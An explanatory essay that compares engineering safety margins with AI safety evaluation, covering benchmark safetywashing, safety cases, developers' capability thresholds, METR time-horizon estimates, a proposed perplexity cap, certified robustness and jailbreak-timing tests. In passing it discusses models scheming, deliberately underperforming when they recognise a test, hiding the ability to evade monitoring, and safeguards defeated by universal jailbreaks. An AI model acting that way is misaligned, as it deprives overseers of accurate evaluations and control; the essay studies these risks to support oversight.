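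A commenter on the post objected instead that correlation doesn't show how much a score rises. If models ranked in the same order on safety and capability, but their safety scores ranged only from 70.0 to 70.5, the correlation would be 1, yet the gain would be too small for a company to advertise. The commenter suggested that a benchmark's usefulness for safetywashing depends on the slope, the amount by which the score rises with capability. Ren and colleagues considered slopes, but their tables of results give only correlations.

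*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication, though it is larger and only partly agrees. It covered 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 48 of which gave usable rankings. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability benchmarks than to others of their own kind. In one popular bias test, models read that Maria and John often go to the gym and are asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A prejudiced model may choose John, but so may one that reasons badly, and the models' accuracy on this test followed their reasoning scores more closely than their scores on other bias tests.

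Refusal was an exception, because models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports the same trade-off among 134 models. Three separate abilities fitted the models' results on eight safety benchmarks much better than one did, so a single "safety score" would combine quantities that can move in opposite directions. The Comet needed separate margins for strength and fatigue life for a similar reason.

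The choice of models and metrics can also create or hide a correlation. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied tests for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. In one test, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. The share of harmless records that a model correctly passed had a correlation of 0.85 with its general knowledge among the first nine models, but only 0.16 among 20 models. A measure that also gave credit for spotting unsafe records still had a correlation of 0.71. On the test's official score, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of 21 real models. Another test counts an agent as safe if it attempts a harmful task and fails, so incompetence can raise its score.

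### Does the structural case answer the argument?

A beam's resistance to overload correlates perfectly with its strength, and a stronger beam is safer under the same load. A high correlation with capability therefore can't prove that a benchmark measures something other than safety. Ren and colleagues accept part of this argument when they say that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents. Their advice about where to direct research still holds, because if larger models will avoid misconceptions anyway, safety researchers can work on something else.

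The comparison with engineering margins is less useful to a developer who wants to present a higher benchmark score as a larger margin. A margin compares capacity with demand, and a benchmark score measures only capacity. A rise on TruthfulQA from 60 to 80 per cent, for example, doesn't show whether a model is truthful enough to use in a pharmacy.

The demand may also rise with the score. Suppose a clinic can tolerate 50 wrong answers a month reaching patients. Its staff use 1,000 answers a month without checking them, and 4 per cent are wrong:

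margin = 50 ÷ 40 − 1 = 0.25

A better model gets only 2 per cent wrong, so the staff trust it more and stop checking 3,000 answers a month. Now 60 wrong answers reach patients:

margin = 50 ÷ 60 − 1 = −0.17

The model's error rate has halved, but the clinic has lost its margin by leaving more answers unchecked, much as drivers with better brakes may drive faster. The clinic could have kept the improvement by limiting unchecked answers to 1,000, as the Air Corps limited how its pilots flew.

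Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose adding some information about demand. In a review of 210 safety benchmarks, they found that 79 per cent relied mainly or only on pass-fail rates, and that only 36 benchmarks distinguished between degrees of harm. They suggest weighting each failure rate by how often people make that kind of request:

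calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8 per cent of test requests about self-harm and 95.1 per cent of those involving hate or toxicity. In a large collection of real conversations, the shares of such requests were 0.05 and 0.14 per cent. By the formula, the model would comply with about 11 self-harm requests and 69 hateful ones in every million requests of all kinds. The failure rates differ by a factor of about two and the expected failures by a factor of six. (Two other rows of their table don't match the formula, apparently because somebody swapped the shares.)

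This formula improves on a bare refusal rate, but it describes typical demand, whereas a limit load is the largest demand expected. A roof designed for average snowfall could collapse in a hard winter. The formula also leaves out how severe each failure is, and people who want a harmful answer can rephrase their requests until one works.

### Safety cases and the limits of borrowing

Other industries often bring together demand, capacity and failure modes in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The idea formally entered British nuclear regulation in 1965, and several AI developers now refer to it in their safety policies. A safety case typically starts with a claim, such as "this model cannot help a novice carry out a serious cyberattack", breaks it into smaller claims, and explains why the test results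 support each one.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* and concluded that the traditional approach to safety cases isn't enough on its own. Engineers design an aircraft to a specification and can trace each part's behaviour back to it, whereas developers train a language model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and find out afterwards what it can do. Without a complete specification, they have no list of required behaviours from which to work out what could go wrong. Some weaknesses appear only in tests that resemble real use, or after release. A supplier may also change a model without telling the companies that built products on it, which makes their earlier test results unreliable.

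Behaviour also depends on context, including the instructions a model receives and the tools and documents it can use, so a margin calculated for the model alone would not account for these effects. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports that, across 34 models, the conditions of use explained more of the variation in both accuracy and safety than any other factor in the analysis. Supplying the models with carefully selected evidence reduced high-risk errors.

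Lee and colleagues slightly oversimplify traditional engineering. They describe systems with well-understood components and known hazards, but the Comet's makers did not learn how soon its cabin would crack until passengers had died. They acknowledge that older safety cases already deal with probabilities, human operators and gradual changes in use, and say the difference lies in when and where the uncertainty arises. The Comet supports that narrower claim. Investigators could put another Comet in a water tank and reproduce the failure, because the design had stayed the same. A company investigating a failure in a model it rents may find that the supplier has already replaced the model.

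In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) think that AI researchers have borrowed too little from safety engineering. In their view, most safety cases for advanced AI are arguments that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing seriously wrong with it. Aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, and testing is only one step. Feakins and colleagues want developers to identify hazards before training, remove those they can, reduce the rest, record who accepted the remaining risk, and keep the case up to date until the system is retired. For example, to limit a model's ability to help with weapons, a developer might change the training data as well as add filters afterwards.

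They add that success in other industries is no reason to adopt AI safety cases that use none of the methods that made safety cases work there. That is a fair challenge to anyone who cites aviation as a precedent. But they concede that many quantitative methods may not cope with systems as complex and unpredictable as AI. They also note that multiplying probability by severity breaks down if the possible harm is human extinction, because even a tiny probability then gives an enormous risk. British regulators' usual test, that a risk be "as low as reasonably practicable", avoids the multiplication but relies on judgment about what is practicable.

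The two papers therefore disagree less than they appear to. Lee and colleagues mainly doubt that an argument fixed at the design stage can remain valid, and Feakins and colleagues want one that developers revise throughout a system's life. OpenAI took a position between them in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026. The company said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run, which extends the argument back into development. But it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

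Even with a better process, someone would still have to decide how much safety to require. Feakins and colleagues cite a technique that reduced the rate of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent, and suggest that a developer might accept the remainder as residual risk. If the rate were 1 per cent in ordinary use, a model would scheme in 10,000 of every million tasks. Feakins and colleagues count setting safety requirements among the most significant challenges for advanced AI, which lacks the established regulations and standards that other industries can draw on. Some AI developers have begun to set their own requirements, such as capability thresholds at which they must add safeguards.

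## Keeping AI models below a danger threshold

A model that is too weak to cause some serious harm is safe in that respect, whoever uses it and whatever its goals. Several developers base their safety policies on this idea. According to a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, they specify in advance which capabilities would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use biological or nuclear weapons. While a model stays below such a threshold, its developer can argue that it doesn't need the stronger safeguards.

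### A margin that capability uses up

In a structure, strength has to exceed a demand. Here the demand is what a harmful project would require of a model, and the model's capability has to fall short of it:

margin below threshold = (capability needed for harm ÷ capability of the model) − 1

Suppose a harmful task needs a score of 150 on some scale. A model that scores 100 has a margin of 0.5, and an improved version that scores 140 has a margin of 0.07. A capability test can still measure safety, but a higher score means a smaller margin, whereas adding strength to a wing widens its margin.

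Testing errors are also more dangerous when the goal is to keep a model below a threshold. Boeing stopped loading the 787 before it broke, so the test gave a lower bound and could only underestimate the aircraft's strength, which is a safe error. A capability test also gives a lower bound, because the model can do at least what it did in the test, but showing that a model is below a threshold requires an upper bound. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, because the testers prompted it badly, or because it held back.

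The threshold is hard to locate. The Frontier Model Forum describes tests in which novices simulate a core sequence of steps in a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. If 5 per cent succeed alone and 20 per cent with the model, the model has quadrupled the success rate. Someone has to decide how large an increase is intolerable and judge how well a simulation predicts a real attack.

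### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of model capability and the safeguards each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

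The policy included a numerical safety buffer, measured in effective compute. Effective compute is the amount of computation used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in methods. If a new method achieves the same result with half the computation, each unit counts as two. Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and aimed to design the tests to give a warning while the level of concern was still a sixfold increase away. The buffer was larger than the testing interval so that training could continue during the tests.

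In the worst case, a model is just below the warning level at one test, and its effective compute has grown fourfold by the next. That compute can then grow by only another factor of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 before the model reaches the level of concern. Airliners have the same factor, but the two margins are not equivalent, because capability typically rises much more slowly than compute. A model with 50 per cent more compute may be only slightly better. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, the fourfold increase would take about seven months and the remaining 1.5-fold increase about two.

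Anthropic also planned to test every three months, because prompting and tools can improve a model without further training. Suppose these improvements are equivalent to 50 per cent more compute each quarter, and the model's effective compute also grows almost fourfold between tests. The total increase is then almost sixfold (4 × 1.5 = 6), which uses up nearly the whole buffer.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found shortcomings, which it lists in a public history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests had finished three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer, because "our current techniques aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions". The company had relied on observation and rough predictions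 instead. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale.

An engineer who wants a wing to break at 1.5 times limit load can calculate the stresses and then test the wing. To place a warning sixfold below a dangerous level, Anthropic would have needed to know how a dangerous ability grows with compute, including in models not yet trained. The sixfold figure was a reasonable target but not a measured margin.

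Version 2.0 of the policy, which took effect that month, kept the fourfold trigger but dropped the sixfold buffer. Instead, Anthropic would informally forecast how much test results might improve before the next round. The new version also extended the three-month interval to six months, to avoid rushed and lower-quality testing. A better test gives a tighter bound on what a model can do now, but a longer interval allows more improvement afterwards. In the example above, six months of better prompting and tools would multiply the model's effective compute by 2.25 instead of 1.5, and the total increase would be ninefold.

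### From a measured gap to a risk report

In May 2025 Anthropic added stronger safeguards against help with weapons when it released Claude Opus 4, its best model at the time, because it could no longer show that the model was below one of its thresholds. It had not established that the model needed these safeguards. It is sensible for a developer to assume that no margin is left when it can't tell whether any is.

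The same difficulty arose with the threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a comprehensive rewrite, followed two weeks later. It introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, with detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports that quantify the risk across all of Anthropic's released models. Version 3.1 clarified that the company could still pause development even where the policy did not require it. This matters more now that the policy no longer contains the original promise in full. Version 3.4 (2026) has been in force since 8 July and covers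 the old safety levels in an appendix.

Anthropic also revised the thresholds. Version 3.0 described the threshold for AI research as compressing two years of progress into one. This could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1 specified the rate of improvement. The two could differ greatly, since researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for the same computers. Version 3.3 then changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to match the danger more closely. Such revisions can make a threshold more accurate, but they also make it difficult to compare this year's margin with last year's.

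### Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the European code

Google DeepMind and OpenAI also used multiples of compute at first to decide when to test their models. In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model). OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, in December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled.

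| | First framework | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Test at 4 times the compute or three months; buffer of 6 times | Test at 4 times or six months; informal forecast (2024) |
| Google DeepMind | Test at 6 times or three months; buffer of unstated size | Alert thresholds, adjusted to the pace of progress (2025) |
| OpenAI | Test at more than 2 times | "High" and "Critical" levels, with no fixed multiple (2025) |

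In the September 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind pairs each dangerous capability level with a lower alert threshold. A model that passes the alert threshold might reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or change the alert threshold. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks without reaching the dangerous level. The gap between the two levels is meant to give early warning, and it did so here if the tests revealed most of what the model could do.

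Under OpenAI's April 2025 revision, a model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. OpenAI doesn't set a fixed distance below either level. In July 2025 it treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. As Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4, OpenAI relied on safeguards instead of claiming that the model was too weak to be dangerous.

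The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that developers can use to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, does ask for a safety margin. Developers who sign it must define measurable tiers of risk, based at least on capability, and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. They must then decide whether each risk is acceptable, with a margin that takes account of three kinds of uncertainty:

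- changes in the sources of risk, such as improvements in capability after the assessment
- weaknesses in the assessment, such as tests that fail to draw out an ability, or a poor record of accuracy in similar assessments
- safeguards that are less effective than expected, for instance because someone gets around them

This list is clearer than anything that accompanied aviation's 1.5 factor, whose purpose NASA's engineers were still disputing eighty years later. However, the code requires only that the margin be appropriate to the risk and gives no number, so one developer might leave a tenfold gap and another 10 per cent, and both could claim to comply. Aviation regulators can at least check whether a wing holds 1.5 times its limit load.

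### METR's evaluation of GPT-5

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has come closer than most to publishing both sides of the ratio. In *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* (2025), it considered whether the model could speed up AI research more than tenfold, sustain itself outside its developer's control, or strategically mislead researchers and sabotage their work.

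METR's main measure is the time horizon, which it calculates in three steps:

1. Skilled people carry out a set of software tasks, and METR records how long each takes them.
2. The model attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

The fitted curve has roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)^k)

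Here k sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1 to 4.5 hours. METR would have become seriously concerned at a horizon of around 40 hours, a full working week.

40 ÷ 2.28 = 17.5

40 ÷ 4.5 = 8.9

On the central estimate, GPT-5 was more than 17 times below the worrying level, and at the top of the interval it was nearly nine times below. If better tools doubled the higher figure to nine hours, GPT-5 would still be 4.4 times below that level. METR also allowed for weaknesses in its testing. Its staff checked the model's attempts for cheating that had counted as success and for failures caused by faulty tasks. They also had assurances from OpenAI about how the model was trained and access to its written reasoning, in some of which GPT-5 recognised that it was being tested. METR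 judged that none of these problems was likely to close so large a gap.

The ratio is less clear-cut than a wing's, because a wing that breaks at 150 kN won't hold 300 kN, but a model with a two-hour horizon will sometimes complete a much longer task. If k were 1, a model with GPT-5's horizon would succeed at about one in 18 tasks that take a person 40 hours. That success rate might be enough for someone who can try repeatedly and recognise a success. The 40-hour threshold was also a judgement, since nobody has observed the level at which a model becomes able to cause these harms.

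The gap was also closing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months more recently. A ratio of 17.5 is about 4.1 doublings, so counting from August 2025, a model would reach 40 hours in early 2028 at the slower rate and around the end of 2026 at the faster one. If the starting point were the top of the confidence interval, it would reach 40 hours in about August 2026 at the faster rate.

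Other evidence supports a faster rate. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before, and that METR's measure shows a similar acceleration. If progress became twice as fast, a buffer of fixed size would last half as long.

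### What was left of the gap in 2026

In February 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The estimate is not strictly comparable with the one for GPT-5, because METR had since enlarged its set of tasks, but the increase is far too large for the added tasks to explain.

| | GPT-5, August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 2.3 hours | 14.5 hours |
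| 40 hours ÷ horizon | 17.5 | 2.8 |
| 95 per cent interval | 1 to 4.5 hours | 6 to 98 hours |
| 40 hours ÷ top of interval | 8.9 | 0.4 |

On the central estimate, the ratio fell by more than four-fifths in six months. The interval is more troubling because its upper end is above 40 hours, so the measurement could no longer show that the model was below the worrying level. METR called the estimate extremely noisy because Claude Opus 4.6 could do nearly all of the available tasks. Anthropic also found it difficult to rule out its own threshold for this model.

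Without that margin, the developer needed different reasons for calling the model safe, though the loss doesn't mean that the model was dangerous. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers more recent models, including Mythos 5. Its argument about misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, rests on eight main claims. Only one, that strong covert capabilities are unlikely, depends on the models being too weak. Most of the others are either that severe misalignment is unlikely or that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

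The report lists as a limitation that capabilities "might change suddenly with scale". In 2024, Anthropic had justified doing without a measured buffer on the grounds that capabilities improved smoothly. The report also acknowledges that models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

By November 2026 Anthropic was slowing down as well. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, says the company had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that at the end of the month the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. It also delayed the first stage of training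 for its next model by six weeks, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). Delays like these give safeguards time to improve, and a capability buffer is meant to give warning before a delay becomes urgent.

### How tests underestimate a model

The simplest error is to test a model with less skill than its users will have. Some of Anthropic's early tests omitted techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason in writing before it answers, and best-of-N, which takes the best of several attempts. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of ten, a tester who allows a single attempt would record a 10 per cent success rate, but a user who makes ten independent attempts would have about a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^10) of at least one success. Anthropic thought its tests were unlikely to have substantially underestimated the models, but it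 began to track such gaps systematically.

Outside testers may also have limited access. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a commentary on that model's release, suggests that the UK government's AI safety institute received only shallow access to the model. Users have much more time than evaluators and can use techniques invented later, so they might draw out a dangerous ability that the evaluators missed. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside groups turn down or switch off its safety filters during testing.

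Improvements made after testing are a separate source of error, because they can make even a perfect test out of date. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed such improvements in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, including giving models tools, better prompts and software that lets them work in steps. Most techniques improved benchmark results as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some as much as a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training. One such technique could use up most of a sixfold buffer, and one of the stronger ones would exceed it several times over. The gains are specific to certain tasks, so they don't simply multiply, but a model that was safely below a threshold on release may not stay there. The NASA auditors wanted projects to recalculate margins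 as hardware aged, and a released model's margin also needs recalculating because new techniques may make the model more capable.

Tests also lag behind the models. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge published in 2020, was once hard enough to separate good models from bad. Understanding AI gives the scores:

| Model | MMLU score |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 32.4% |
| GPT-3 | 43.9% |
| GPT-4 | 86.4% |
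| GPT-4o | 88.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2% |

About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93 per cent. Near that ceiling, a large gain in ability may add only a point or two. A danger test with a similar ceiling can show that a model has reached the level of its hardest questions, but not how far past them it has gone. METR had this problem when it tested Claude Opus 4.6. Writing harder tasks is slow, particularly when skilled people must spend days on each one to establish how long it takes.

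A model that recognises a test may also deliberately perform badly. More attempts and better prompts would correct for clumsy testing, but not necessarily for this. Static tests of wings don't have this problem, because a wing can't deliberately break early.

### A common limit for AI companies

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the leading AI companies agree on "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" (OpenAI, *People must remain in control of the future*). These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models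 do.

Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as a common measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had made the case for it eight days earlier. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards predicting text as the source of the intelligence that other training methods then put to use. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text. This stage is called pretraining, and they can measure its success as follows:

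loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of 2.08 and a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Better models have lower loss and perplexity, so a shared limit would be a minimum. Developers would agree not to train a model below it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

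Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own, but named three drawbacks of loss as the basis for a limit. The first is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from rewards to solve problems and write code. Faisal gives the figures that Kaplan used, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI:

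| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Similarly, three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most. This is the most serious objection, because capping capability requires an upper bound on what a model can do.

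The same problem applies to Anthropic's original sixfold buffer. The 2023 policy gave loss as an example of how to track effective compute. If Anthropic had measured the buffer by loss, reinforcement learning could have carried a model through it with little visible change in loss.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could avoid the limit by worsening its model's loss without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite, because it gives a probability of zero to something that does occur. In a milder version, if a model gave a probability of one in a million to tokens that make up 1 per cent of the text, its loss would rise by up to 0.01 × 13.8, or 0.14, and its perplexity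 by up to about 15 per cent. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would catch the obvious tricks, but it may be unclear whether some changes, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once, count as cheating.

Even honest companies may produce figures that can't be compared, because they divide text into tokens differently, as the blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 2,000. If one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, their losses per token are 2.0 and 2.5, and their perplexities are 7.4 and 12.2. Scoring models per character on a common set of test texts would remove this difference. Larsen and colleagues expect a third party could provide the texts fairly easily.

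The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply, states that Anthropic has thousands of training environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, the limit could make models more dangerous at a given level of capability.

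In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52 per cent as fast as the best scores overall, with a confidence interval from 35 to 75 per cent. On that estimate, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress, so models that would otherwise reach a danger threshold in a year might take two. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' private models. If pretraining were capped, those companies would also have more reason to put their effort into other methods.

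Larsen and colleagues would still support the limit as one part of a broader agreement. They worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods that the limit stopped them from using. If a company later broke the agreement, or someone stole the methods, capability could jump. A buffer based on steady growth would give little warning of such a jump. But they argue that a temporary delay is worth having unless the later jump does more harm than the delay does good.

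Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: capability after all training is complete, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors inside the companies would check the results. The evasion measure is the closest to a structural margin, because it compares a model's ability to hide its actions with a monitor's ability to detect them. A company could widen that margin by improving the monitor or by holding back the model. The measure still depends on the model performing as well as it can during the test, and a model that can evade monitoring may also be able to hide that ability.

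Kaplan's measures could also support a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for AI research. Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen if one didn't. Until someone sets a limit, no one can calculate how far below it any model is.

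## Measuring how much attack an AI safeguard withstands

Once a developer can no longer argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous, its safety case rests largely on safeguards, so someone has to measure how much attack they can withstand. The closest AI counterpart of a structural margin comes from image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. An attacker can often change a classifier's answer by altering a picture too slightly for people to notice. Researchers proposed many defences that worked only until someone tried a stronger attack.

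*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) called this a "cat-and-mouse game". Its alternative was a robustness certificate, a proof that no change smaller than a certain size, called the certified radius, can alter the classifier's answer for a given picture.

### How randomized smoothing works

Other researchers had already proposed the method, called randomized smoothing, but had proved smaller radii than it can support. It has four steps:

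1. Make many copies of the picture and add different random noise to each.
2. Classify every copy and take the most common answer.
3. From the votes, calculate a lower bound on the probability of that answer (p₁) and an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up (p₂).
4. Convert the two probabilities into a radius.

certified radius = (σ ÷ 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With noise of 0.5 and bounds of 0.99 and 0.01:

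certified radius = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) = 1.16

The size of an attack is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the picture's values. If the full range of a value counts as 1, an attack of size 1.0 could change one value by its full range, or 1,000 values by about 3 per cent each.

The proof uses the worst classifier that could have produced the same votes, which has a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift an attack causes. Changing the picture shifts the cloud of noisy copies towards that boundary. An attack of size 1.0 moves the cloud by 1.0 ÷ 0.5 = 2 standard deviations. The centre of the cloud started 2.33 standard deviations from the boundary, so the original answer still gets at least 63 per cent of the votes. At an attack size of 1.16, its share could fall to half, and the guarantee ends.

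Suppose the designers assume that attackers will make changes no larger than 1.0. This assumption plays the part of limit load:

margin = 1.16 ÷ 1.0 − 1 = 0.16

With a required factor of 1.5, the margin would be 1.16 ÷ 1.5 − 1, or −0.23. The extra factor would serve almost entirely to cover larger attacks than expected, because the proof already establishes the strength. The proof is better evidence of strength than any wing test, but the evidence about demand is much worse. Engineers can measure gusts, whereas somebody chose the assumed attack size of 1.0, and attackers may exceed it.

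### What a certificate costs and what it leaves out

Noise makes pictures harder to recognise, so a larger radius lowers accuracy. The usual test is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that the classifier labels correctly with a radius larger than the one stated. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reported the best results until then for its type of method. The table gives accuracy on unaltered pictures in brackets.

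| Radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 74% (79%) |
| 1.0 | 37% (57%) | 64% (79%) |
| 2.0 | 19% (57%) | 40% (68%) |
| 3.0 | 12% (44%) | 29% (68%) |

The later method removes most of the noise before classifying each copy. Noise removal sometimes goes wrong and produces a misleading picture, so Hedayatnia and colleagues trained the classifier on the most misleading cases they could find. They tested only 100 ImageNet pictures, so the 74 per cent is uncertain by about nine points either way. That uncertainty is too small to explain the improvement since 2019, but it might explain their six-point lead over the previous method.

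Even the best smoothed classifier makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures than an unsmoothed one. A related but larger classifier, used in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), was 88.6 per cent accurate before smoothing. Certification also takes a lot of computing, since Hedayatnia and colleagues classified 10,000 noisy copies of each picture to certify it. Even if all 10,000 copies receive the same label, the lower bound on the probability of that label is only about 0.9993, which limits the radius to 1.6 at a noise level of 0.5. Certifying a radius of 2.0 with that many copies requires more noise, which reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures from 79 to 68 per cent.

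A certificate covers only one way of measuring change. A standard ImageNet picture has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values. Brightening every value by one step out of 255 would be practically invisible, but the size of that change is √150,528 ÷ 255 = 1.52, which is outside the radius of 1.16. Moving the object slightly or turning the picture can produce a far larger change by this measure. The classifier may well cope with all of these changes, but the certificate does not guarantee it.

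Cohen and colleagues proved that this limit is built into the method. For any change larger than the radius, some classifier with the same voting probabilities would give a different answer, so the votes alone can't support a wider guarantee. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to certify regions of other shapes with other kinds of noise, but those guarantees also have boundaries. A certified answer can still be wrong, because the certificate shows only that the answer is stable.

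### Hours of expert work

Someone who wants a language model's help with a weapon can completely reword a request and still be asking for the same thing, so attacks aren't limited to small changes. Developers and government testers therefore measure how much work it takes to defeat the model's safeguards. A technique that gets past the safeguards is called a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests.

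The main public figures come from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of government tests on more than 30 systems. The institute's experts pose as attackers and record how long they take to find a universal jailbreak. They found one for every system whose safeguards they tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

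| Model | Type of request | Time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| First of two leading systems | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Second, released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | Cyberattacks | 6 hours |

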